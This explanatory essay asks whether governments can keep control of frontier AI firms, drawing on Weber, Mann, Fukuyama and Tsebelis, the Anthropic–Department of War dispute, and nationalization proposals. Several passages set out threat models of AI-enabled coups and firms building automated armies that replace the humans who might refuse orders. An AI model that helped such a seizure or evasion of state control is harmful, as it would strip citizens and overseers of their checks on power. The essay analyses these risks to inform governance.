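# Whether governments can keep control of frontier AI firms, and whether institutions with many vetoes can respond in time to automated military power

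## What it means for a government to control an AI firm

A frontier AI firm, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These firms are subject to ordinary law. They pay tax, sign government contracts and answer to courts, and police with a warrant can enter their offices. It is less clear whether an elected government could still make such a company obey if the company's AI systems could do the work of most employees and could be used to design and build an army of machines that needs no soldiers.

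No such company exists in December 2026. But the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading firms. Armed forces already use them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal notes that Anthropic's model Claude supported US military operations in Iran.

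### Knowing, deciding and enforcing

A government controls a firm if it can learn what the firm is doing, order it to stop or change, and enforce the order against the firm's will. The last condition is the most important. It echoes the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance, which *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) takes as a starting point. If a firm complies because it profits from doing so, its compliance doesn't show whether the government could have forced it to. Singh and Reuel object to accounts that treat states and AI firms purely as rivals, since governments subsidise the firms and the firms supply governments with surveillance tools and weapons. The two do cooperate most of the time, but control concerns what happens when they want different things.

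The hardest part of controlling an AI firm may be knowing what it is doing, because officials cannot halt a project they have not heard about. Segal points out that the leading firms understand what they are building better than their regulators do. Money explains much of this gap. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training and the make-up of the data.

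Deciding means that someone with authority settles on an order and nobody who can block it does so. Enforcing means getting the order obeyed. Singh and Reuel list some ways a state can do this: cut a firm off from the electricity grid, restrict its supply of chips, or limit private work on autonomous weapons. The police and, in the last resort, the army back up all of these measures.

A government can have two of these and lack the other. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War (the name since 2025 for the Department of Defense) over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department declared the firm a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and from contractors' work on them. Segal observes that the military was using Claude in Iran at the time. The department was able to decide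 against the firm, but this did not show that it could do without Claude.

### Force, capacity and vetoes

Enforcement rests on the state's monopoly on force, which means that only the state may use or license violence on its territory, and that it can defeat anyone who disputes this. The idea comes from Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defined the state by its means because states have pursued too many different ends to be defined by any of them. For Weber, a state is a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory, and everyone else may use force only so far as the state permits. Security guards and arms manufacturers do not break the monopoly, but a private army that the state had not licensed and could not defeat would. Robert Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize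 power* (2025) calls this "self-built hard power" and treats it as a separate danger from the subversion of an existing army. Companies have had armies before. According to Singh and Reuel, the British East India Company had its own troops, collected taxes and ran a structure of government by the nineteenth century.

Weber also argued that a ruler needs, besides the right to rule, a staff that obeys and the material means of administration and war. In his account, monarchs built the modern state by taking those means from the nobles and other magnates who had owned them privately. A government that ran its offices and armed forces on models that a company owned and could switch off would have handed some of those means back to private owners.

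State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, as distinct from its legal right to make them. The sociologist Michael Mann drew this distinction in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), in terms that political scientists still use. Despotic power is the range of things a state's leaders may do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across its whole territory. Chinese and Roman emperors had almost unlimited despotic power, but much of their realm was beyond their reach. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot execute people or seize their property on a whim, but the state taxes income at source, stores a vast amount of information about its citizens and can enforce its decisions almost anywhere within the day.

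Giving a state more power to command does not make it better able to carry out its decisions. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some of that ability in exchange for their despotism, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. But he described democratic states as strong towards individuals and weak groups and "feeble in relation to dominant groups", at least by the standard of most earlier states. His generalisations about industrial societies were more tentative than those about agrarian ones, and he was writing about the capitalist class as a whole. Still, a company that did most of an economy's work would clearly be a dominant group. Mann also observed that the techniques that help a state carry out its decisions, such as literacy, coinage and fast communication, never belonged to the state alone. The same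 is true of AI, except that a few companies own the best of it.

Governments can have trouble reaching decisions as well as carrying them out. A vetocracy is a political system in which so many actors can block a decision that little gets decided. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama's essay *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) defines the word more narrowly, as the process by which American checks and balances make it extremely difficult to reach collective decisions based on electoral majorities. Polarisation makes the problem acute. In October 2013 the Tea Party wing of the Republican Party, a minority, was able to threaten the working of the whole federal government in a dispute over spending and debt.

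His slower examples show the mechanism better. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland planned to dredge its harbour for a new class of container ships. The plan needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, two federal agencies for wildlife and fisheries, and their Californian counterparts, and opponents went to court to challenge one scheme after another for disposing of the toxic mud. The final plan came in 1994 and cost many times the original estimate. Budgets show the same contrast between countries. In Britain the Treasury writes the budget on the cabinet's instructions, and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. An American budget spends months in committees, where members trade their support for concessions. Opponents who lose in Congress can also challenge a law in the courts, as they did with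 the Affordable Care Act, and a wealthy AI firm could do the same with any order against it.

Dredging and budgets are routine business, so they provide little evidence of how fast the same institutions would act in an emergency. Fukuyama also warned that giving the executive new powers to get round a deadlocked legislature often creates as many problems as it solves. Having many veto players (people or bodies whose agreement a change of policy requires) makes it harder for a government to act against a firm, but it also offers protection when the government itself is the threat.

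### People who can refuse

Every order has to be carried out by people, who may refuse. In a recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent hundreds of soldiers to the National Assembly and other sites. He ordered them to drag the lawmakers out, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025). Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* recounts that lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances while special operations troops smashed windows. Enough members got inside to vote the decree down unanimously. Martial law lasted six hours, according to Dayton Daily News' *Yoon Suk Yeol removed as South Korea's president over short-lived martial law*.

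The constitution gave the assembly that power, but it had failed before: in 1952 a president ignored the assembly's resolution. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* attributes the different outcome in 2024 to how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded. Troops and police carried out the illegal orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted. A vote restrains a president only if the armed forces and police treat it as binding. Resistance was uneven, however. Newsday reported that the Constitutional Court removed the national police chief from office after finding that he had obeyed orders he clearly knew were unconstitutional.

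*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces them, explains why this check is so general. States depend on citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. A government that treats its security forces too badly, or the part of the population they come from, risks a coup, or indifference when somebody else attempts one. Units or individual members can also refuse particular orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. The paper's evidence that this dependence restrains governments comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, so they need taxes less and are freer to ignore their citizens. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because oil states differ from others in many ways and still need human soldiers.

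Machines that follow orders would remove the check that human reluctance provides. If the force outside the assembly in Seoul had consisted of obedient robots, the outcome would have depended on who controlled them and how well the barricades withstood them. The same reasoning applies inside a company, where a chief executive who wanted to defy the state today would need engineers, guards, accountants and suppliers to cooperate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how firms use their own AI systems internally, argues that a traditional coup takes many human conspirators, whereas a small group with highly advanced AI could organise one alone. It also points out that human intermediaries leave paper trails. If AI replaced these employees, the state would lose people who might refuse to take part and who would often have told someone about the plan.

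Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that an automated force would need to be able to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers have a duty to do, and to resist anyone who tried illegally to reprogram it. He wants rival political factions to audit such systems jointly and a large supermajority to approve the principles built into them, partly because the president, legislature and court may each claim to be the lawful authority in a constitutional crisis. Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea in its published guidance for Claude. It asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always required, and to refuse to help even when the request comes from Anthropic. This is a serious attempt at the problem, but it has an obvious weakness as a means of public control, because the company that might need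 restraining also writes the rule, trains the model on it and can revise it.

### The response window

All of this takes time, and time gives a simple test. Call the response window *W*: the time between the first usable sign that a firm could escape control and the moment after which nobody could stop it. Control is lost if

*T*(notice) + *T*(decide) + *T*(enforce) > *W*

where the three terms are the time the government takes to recognise the sign, to settle on an order that holds, and to carry the order out.

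In a hypothetical case, the first sign of trouble is an unexplained surge in a firm's orders for robot parts, and the firm will be beyond the government's reach eighteen months later. Officials take five months to understand what the orders mean, the legislature takes twelve to pass a law, and agencies take four to shut the plants. The response takes twenty-one months, three too many, even though every body did its job. If an official already had the legal power to act without a new vote, and took one month to decide, the total would fall to ten months. Saving a month at any stage shortens the total equally, so a country with many vetoes might make up for them by watching more closely. But if the government has no working means of enforcement, enforcement never happens, and moving faster at the earlier stages doesn't help.

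Secrecy shortens the window for action by delaying the first usable sign. The end of the window is harder to identify, since a firm might escape government control without using force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, through means that include patents on an unprecedented scale and influence over regulation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes an even less visible route, in which governments come to depend on a firm's systems for critical operations and gradually lose power to the firm without anyone having planned it. The test works better for a sudden break than for this gradual shift, where the last chance to act may pass unnoticed. It also measures only whether a government could stop a firm, and a government that has enough time may not use it, or may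 use it for bad ends.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could push a society out of this corridor on either side. The society could end up with a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and commands everyone, or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private actors with better machines.

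There are four main views on how control of AI firms will develop. Some people think the state will keep control because the consequences of losing it would be too serious. Others expect a government with many vetoes to act too slowly and fall behind. A third group worries more about the state's own control of AI than about companies escaping state control. A fourth expects no confrontation, because competition between firms and the slow spread of the technology will give governments enough time.

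## The view that the state will keep control because it cannot afford to lose it

People who expect governments to keep control of AI firms think that a government would do whatever it took to stop a company it saw growing stronger than itself, and that the company would lose. They base this on the government's motive and don't claim that officials are quick or well informed. Several writers and executives stated this view in March 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, but one of its main advocates had published a version almost two years earlier.

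### Why no state would accept a rival

Ben Thompson, an analyst of the technology business, set out the argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. It has four premises:

1. Law binds only where somebody can enforce it, so in the last resort power belongs to whoever can use force.
2. A few capabilities are strong enough to limit what even the United States can do. It could bomb Iran, but it can't do the same to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
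3. If AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, or becomes so, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
4. No state tolerates an independent power of that kind.

Thompson concludes that Anthropic has to accept a subordinate position and let Congress and the President decide how its models are used. Otherwise, Thompson argues, the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei", its chief executive.

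Thompson took the nuclear comparison from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei's remark makes the argument awkward for Anthropic to answer, though it doesn't make the comparison true. Thompson grants that current models obviously do not rival the US military, so his third premise is a claim about where the technology is heading. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, he meant the argument to describe how governments behave and did not endorse the department's conduct. He would rather have elected officials decide, but a dictatorship would have the same reason to act.

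The fourth premise, that no state tolerates a rival, is ambiguous. It may mean that no government would willingly accept one, which is hard to dispute. It may also mean that a government would succeed in removing one, which depends on what officials notice and how fast they move. Thompson argues for the first claim and mostly assumes the second.

Economics writer Noah Smith reached the same conclusion by arguing from the state's monopoly on force in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, republished by Asia Times). If a private militia can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe. This is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. The owner of one bomb could not defeat the US military, but could destroy a city and nobody could prevent it. Since people in the AI industry expect their systems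 to become at least that powerful, Smith thinks a firm that demands full control over its systems is in effect asking to own nuclear weapons.

Competition between firms would not reassure Smith. He argues that if one company controlled a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies did, a handful of warlords would rule, and governments would be subordinate to them all. He concludes that a firm must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, with "simply no third option". He says it is unreasonable to expect any state not to *try* to seize control once AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction, but he does not show that the attempt would work.

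### A warning and a forecast

Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told a technology summit that an industry which took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military should expect "nationalization of our technology" (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). The workers who would lose their jobs mostly vote Democratic, while the quarrel with the military offends a different set of voters. Karp feared a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree only on taking over the companies. He had a commercial interest in the matter, because Palantir builds Anthropic's models into its military software and would have had to rework its products without them.

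Other executives took the idea seriously. Futurism reported that Elon Musk called Karp's remark a good point, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, though he didn't think this likely on the current path. On the left, Ackerman (2026) also called for government control. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he argued that the government should seize the AI companies without compensation, and described this as a question of sovereignty. But he wrote the piece to make the American left comfortable with taking industries from their owners, which suggests that it wasn't yet comfortable with doing so.

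The most specific prediction came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading firms would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He imagined something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to literal nationalization.

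Some of what Aschenbrenner predicted has happened. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Days later President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. So intelligence officials are involved, and the firms' cooperation is voluntary in roughly the sense that Aschenbrenner implied with his quotation marks. But the firms have not merged and still compete, and Congress has not funded a national project, though his deadline is more than a year away.

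### What a government stands to lose

A government has several reasons to contain a powerful firm, and they change with what the firm can do.

Survival is the government's clearest motive for keeping control. A firm with an unbeatable army would end the government's ability to make anyone obey, so the government has a very strong reason to stop it. It also has reason to act before the army exists, even at the risk of lawsuits and lost growth. Once the army exists, moving against the firm risks defeat, and a prudent leader might prefer to negotiate. A firm that could automate every job but had no weapons would leave the police and the army in place. It would threaten the government's survival more slowly, as more of the state's own work came to depend on the firm's systems.

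Automating every job would affect nearly every household and eliminate the wages that governments tax at source, so voters would demand action early. But the income would become the firm's profits, and the government would need those profits to fund everything else. It would have equally good reasons to take command of the firm and to keep it running. An automated army, by contrast, could be built without putting anyone but soldiers out of work, and few voters would feel its effects until somebody used it. The public anger that Karp describes would therefore be weakest against the firm that most threatened the state.

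Fear of rival states gives a government a reason to take control of AI firms, but also a reason not to slow those firms down. Aschenbrenner thought that no private company could protect its models from Chinese espionage without help from the intelligence agencies, and that this alone would bring the government in. But Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, warned in October 2026 that if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would carry on, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A government that thinks this way will want a firm that automates jobs to grow as fast as possible, for the sake of the economy, and a firm that is building an army to finish it and hand it over. In both cases, the government may command the firm without restraining it at all.

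Officials also want to keep their own power. Mass unemployment threatens them at the next election and gives their opponents a cause. In The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), Karp said the danger to the industry would come when politicians worked out that "this is the one winning issue". A private army is a greater threat to officials, since it could remove them all at once. The wish to keep power usually favours public control of the firm, but it wouldn't for officials whom the firm offered a place in the new order, or for a leader who expected to lose office and saw the firm's machines as a way to stay.

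### What a government can reach

An AI model depends on chips, large data centres with a steady supply of electricity, and engineers to maintain it. A state can reach any of these that are on its territory. It can cut off a firm's electricity or chips or send inspectors into a data centre, and its courts can order an executive to appear. According to *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, AI would have to advance very quickly for a firm to evade a determined government that had jurisdiction over its staff and leaders.

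The government could also control AI firms through their suppliers. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which hold contracts with the Department of War. Thompson thought that banning contractors from doing any business with Anthropic would "decimate" it, though he noted that the law did not appear to allow so wide a ban. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a more direct route through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used the act to take up the available computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the government would not have to own any AI company.

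The US government was able to control a frontier AI firm in June 2026, at least one willing to obey. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) recounts that an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. barring all foreign nationals, including the firm's own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched the models off for every customer the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The episode shows how quickly the government can act against a company that has customers, staff and offices to protect, but not what would happen if the company refused.

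These levers could weaken. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that companies have planned data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. American police have no authority there. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can also be moved across a border, unlike a power station. US policy may weaken the levers further. To protect households from rising electricity bills, the Trump administration has pressed AI companies to pay for new generating capacity, and Kupor suggested that they could provide their own power. Police can still reach a data centre that has its own power station, but a utility can't turn it off.

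### The nuclear precedent

The US government was slow to pursue nuclear weapons, which are the favourite precedent for this view. In Aschenbrenner's account, it set up a committee on uranium after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and then did very little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter. The physicist Leo Szilard thought that official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year.

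President Truman did not sign the Atomic Energy Act until 1 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima. The act gave a new civilian commission ownership of fissile material and of nearly all the plants that produced it, and it made information about atomic weapons secret by default. Congress first allowed companies to own nuclear reactors in 1954. Aschenbrenner notes that even now private contractors make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

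This is strong evidence that a democracy can put a decisive technology entirely under public control, but the government had paid for the bomb and already owned it, so Congress did not have to take it from anyone. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) tries to address this difference with a thought experiment in which a private company has built the first two atomic bombs in 1945 and will supply them only with a switch that disarms them over cities. Torenberg, who writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asks what Truman should do. Most readers will agree that Truman would not have accepted the company's terms, but the thought experiment does not explain how he would have obtained the bombs if the company had refused to change them.

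Another difference is that private investors are funding AI. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of US national income at their peak. The New Atlantis puts the same share today at roughly $100 billion, which is about what investors in a single AI project, Stargate, had committed to spend each year. Thompson accepts that AI had to begin in private companies, because only firms that sell to everyone can raise so much, and the government is just one customer among many. He also accepts that inspectors can track fissile material far more easily than software. According to the LessWrong essay, the US government greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, slowed that of missile technology somewhat, and failed to control cryptography. AI is easy to copy, like cryptography, but it needs large, visible industrial plants, as nuclear weapons do.

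Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the comparison between AI chips and atomic bombs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports his objection that the same chips serve video games, logistics and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family, which he wouldn't do with atomic bombs. He has an interest in the matter because he sells the chips, but his point explains why a government can't simply repeat what it did in 1946, since more than a billion people use AI and hardly anyone outside the armed forces had a use for a bomb.

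### Control without ownership

For this reason, most people who hold this view expect soft nationalization, in which a government controls private AI firms through contracts, security rules, licences and influence over their boards, without taking ownership of them. The Cairo Review describes how this control could escalate. The government first finds out what firms are doing, through reporting rules, tests of models and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then sets conditions, such as a say over the release of models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Later it brings the firms into its own operations, with classified projects, secure sites and priority access to chips and power. It would seize the firms only if these steps failed or a crisis struck, because a takeover raises questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that would take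 a long time to settle.

The early stages give the government two things that control requires, knowledge and the right to issue orders. Drawing firms into military work gives it more ways to enforce those orders, but also makes it need the firms more. The United States has gone only part of the way. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary channel through which firms can give the government access to new models 30 days before release. In the order against Anthropic that same month, officials used a power over releases that no settled procedure governs.

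Other forms of control are possible. The US government has already taken a stake in the chip maker Intel, and Trump has shown interest in doing the same with AI firms. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. A government could also hold its own copy of a model's weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with the weights can use a model regardless of the vendor's policy. That would protect the government against being cut off, but it would not stop the firm from using its own copy.

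China has much more leverage over its companies and therefore less need to seize them. The Cairo Review lists data rules, model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power among the tools Beijing already uses to steer its AI firms. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make those firms valuable. According to the article, even in a crisis Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions to managers.

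### Whether the motive reaches the people who must act

The officials who act for the state have different incentives from the state as a whole. A senator who forces a confrontation with an AI firm makes a rich enemy, takes the blame for any lost economic growth and looks foolish if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the confrontation succeeds, everyone benefits, including colleagues who kept quiet. Each official therefore has some reason to leave the confrontation to someone else.

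Events in the autumn of 2026 give this worry some support. The US government was slow to accept powers that AI firms were offering it, which is odd if governments cannot risk losing control of those firms. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, on 30 November Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block the training or release of dangerous models, and OpenAI's leaders asked for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Amodei had first called for oversight eleven weeks earlier, and no new law had followed. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to burden smaller competitors. Trump had promised in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Senator Mark Warner said that nobody yet knew what authority the new AI chief would have, according to MeriTalk's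 *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

Another explanation is that the executive branch believes it already has enough power. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, another leader of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank, complains that no specific statute limits this power. Officials with such freedom have little reason to want a law that would define it. If this explanation is right, the delay is better evidence about Congress than about how much control the president wants.

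Officials also have to believe in the danger before they will act on it, and Smith's own essay is evidence that they are hard to convince. He thinks AI agents will soon be more powerful than any gun, and suspects that governments have not regulated them as weapons because nobody has yet used them to commit an atrocity. He compares the agents to airliners, which few people saw as weapons before September 2001. The LessWrong essay likewise says that states will want to control AI to the extent that they believe in its potential. Aschenbrenner calls the timing an open question, and allows that the government might not understand what is happening until AI is already rapidly improving itself.

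Those who hold the view have replies to both problems. Karp answers the first by arguing that elections will turn the state's interest into each politician's interest. This is convincing for lost jobs, but much less so for a secret army, which has no victims who could organise against it until it is too late. The LessWrong essay relies more on national security officials, whose job is to watch the balance of power and who would probably notice a shift before elected politicians did. Without waiting for a vote, a couple of them could visit each firm and ask to be kept informed. Bringing AI under control could also greatly advance their careers, so private incentives may favour action in the agencies even where they favour delay in Congress.

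Gruber (2026), on the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected that Thompson wanted to leave decisions to Congress, yet Congress was absent from the whole affair. In his interview, Thompson acknowledged the objection that Congress can hardly ever pass serious technology laws. He replied that if it can't, a private executive will make the decisions, and no government will put up with that indefinitely. This explains why someone in government, most likely the president, would act, but not when.

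Aschenbrenner cites Covid to argue that officials will take AI seriously and act once the threat is close enough. In late February 2020 American officials were still playing down the disease, and the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than a tenth of national income, a response that was "late, crude, blunt". Covid does show that a government with many veto players can move very fast when enough people are frightened. But people could see hospitals filling up, and Congress mostly handed out money, which nobody had much reason to block. An AI firm could keep its work secret, fight an order in court, and use the weeks that officials spent catching up to make itself harder to stop.

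## The view that a slow state will be outpaced

People who expect AI firms to outpace governments mostly agree that a government would want to stop a firm that was growing stronger than itself. But the government would also need the votes, money and expertise to do it, and by the time it has them the firm may be too powerful to stop.

Bullock and colleagues mention a small case in which a government acted slowly even though it had the information it needed. A tax department tested a machine-learning system that looked for fraudulent companies, and inspectors confirmed that some of the companies it flagged did not exist. The department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. It had a strong financial motive to act, and its opponents were far weaker than a frontier AI firm.

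### Why many vetoes leave little room for change

George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, explained why some governments find it much harder than others to change course. He imagined politicians setting two budgets, for defence and social security, with each possible pair of budgets shown as a point on a sheet of paper. Each politician has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it. If a circle is centred on a politician's favourite point and passes through the present policy, that politician would prefer any point inside the circle to the present policy.

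A single ruler can move policy to their favourite point. Two politicians who must both agree can move it only to a point inside both their circles, and three only to a point inside all three. Tsebelis calls this overlap the winset. Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset and may leave no overlap. Moving one player's favourite point further from the others' along the same line shrinks the winset.

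The same reasoning can be shown on a scale from 0, the control a government has over an AI firm today, to 10, complete control. Suppose the Senate wants 8, the House 5 and the President 2. Each will accept anything closer to its favourite than 0 is, so the House will go up to 10 but the President only up to 4. No law stronger than 4 can pass, although two of the three want more. If another body with a veto wants 1, the limit falls to 2. If it wants 6 instead, the limit stays at 4, because the President is already harder to satisfy. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Counting vetoes can therefore mislead, because a president, House and Senate who think alike behave almost like one player.

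A small winset rules out big changes, and it may also rule out small ones, because a slight improvement may not be worth the effort of passing a law. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), also by Tsebelis, uses this reasoning about winsets to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed while modest changes to health policy later passed.

Some evidence supports the theory. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) examined laws on working hours and conditions in parliamentary democracies. It found that countries with few veto players passed more of the important laws, while those with many passed few important laws and a lot of minor ones. Until 1987, European Union members in practice decided by unanimity, so every government had a veto. After they moved to qualified majorities, they passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years. Both examples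 involve ordinary lawmaking, though, and an emergency changes what veto holders stand to gain or lose by blocking action.

It does so because the alternative to a new law is whatever happens without one, which may be worse than the present. Suppose the firm is growing so fast that the government's control will fall from 0 to −5 if nobody acts. The President, whose preferred level is 2, will now accept anything up to 9, because 9 and −5 are equally far from 2. The same three players with the same preferences can then pass a law more than twice as strong. But this happens only if they believe control is about to fall, and a President who thinks the firm is harmless will still accept nothing above 4.

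### Ten consents

Wildavsky and Pressman (1973), in *Implementation*, studied how a federal agency tried to create jobs for the long-term unemployed in Oakland, the city whose harbour took so long to dredge. They concluded, in a passage that appears in *Can Implementation Work?*, that people should normally expect new programmes to "fail to get off the ground" or at best to start late. Their explanation treats every approval that a programme needs as a separate hurdle and multiplies the chances of clearing each one. If *n* people must consent, and each does so with probability *p* regardless of the others, the chance of action is

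*P* = *p*ⁿ

If an order needs ten independent consents and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that it is issued is about 11 percent. At 90 percent each, the chance is about 35 percent. It reaches one half only when each consent is about 93 percent likely, so ten people who all probably favour an order may well fail to issue it.

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Alexander (1989) found in *Improbable Implementation* that the pessimistic result depends on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference. If each consent is 99 percent likely, the chance of action is 90 percent. If the ten bodies form three blocs whose members always agree, only three consents are needed, and at 80 percent each the chance is 51 percent.

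A refusal also doesn't have to be final. If supporters can go back once to anyone who refuses, with the same odds as before, the chance of obtaining all ten consents rises from 11 percent to 66 percent. A lot of legislation survives this way. But going back takes time, so in ordinary politics a veto often just delays legislation. A firm that needs only a few more months would benefit from the delay as much as from a final refusal.

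Delays add up when each body waits for the one before it. Suppose five consents take a month each, four take two months and one takes six. In sequence they take nineteen months, but if all ten bodies work at once they take six. In the earlier hypothetical case, the government had eighteen months before the firm escaped, and it needed nine of them to notice the danger and shut the plants. That left nine months for the consents, so the government would fail if they came in sequence and have three months to spare if the bodies worked at once. But some steps can't overlap. A court can't rule on an order that nobody has issued, and an agency can't spend money that the legislature hasn't voted.

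The assumption that players decide independently is the one most likely to fail, because frightening news reaches everyone at once. Suppose the country is alarmed half the time, when each player is 99 percent likely to agree, and calm the other half, when each is 61 percent likely to. Each player still agrees 80 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all ten agree rises from 11 percent to about 46 percent. That chance is 90 percent in alarmed periods and below 1 percent in calm ones.

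This fits the American response to Covid, which was slow until people became alarmed and then very fast. It is a good reason to doubt that a government with many vetoes is permanently paralysed. But it also means that such a government acts after people become alarmed, and those who expect it to be outpaced argue that this may be too late.

### Hammond's forecast

Vetoes can stop a government from acting against a particular firm. Samuel Hammond, an economist who co-wrote the paper on artificial general intelligence and free societies, thinks slow governments will lose ground much more widely. He made his case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-essay series.

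Hammond begins by imagining that everyone can buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could stop caring about privacy, line their houses and underwear with lead, or accept a state powerful enough to inspect everybody's glasses. They couldn't rely on everyone agreeing not to use the glasses, because each person would gain by owning a pair whatever the others did. Hammond thinks AI is already close to this, since it can use Wi-Fi signals to see people in a room and identify keystrokes from the sound of typing.

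Hammond draws on economics to explain why governments would suffer. The form institutions take depends partly on how difficult or expensive it is to find information, strike bargains, monitor people and enforce rules. When that changes, institutions change too. Hammond cites research on the United States between 1817 and 1905, when railways and the telegraph helped the federal bureaucracy grow by making it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. AI could help governments in the same way, but liberal constitutions limit what governments may monitor, and private organisations adopt AI much faster. For instance, the American constitution's protection against self-incrimination would limit the government's use of an AI lie detector, but most private organisations would face no such limit. Hammond therefore expects "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society".

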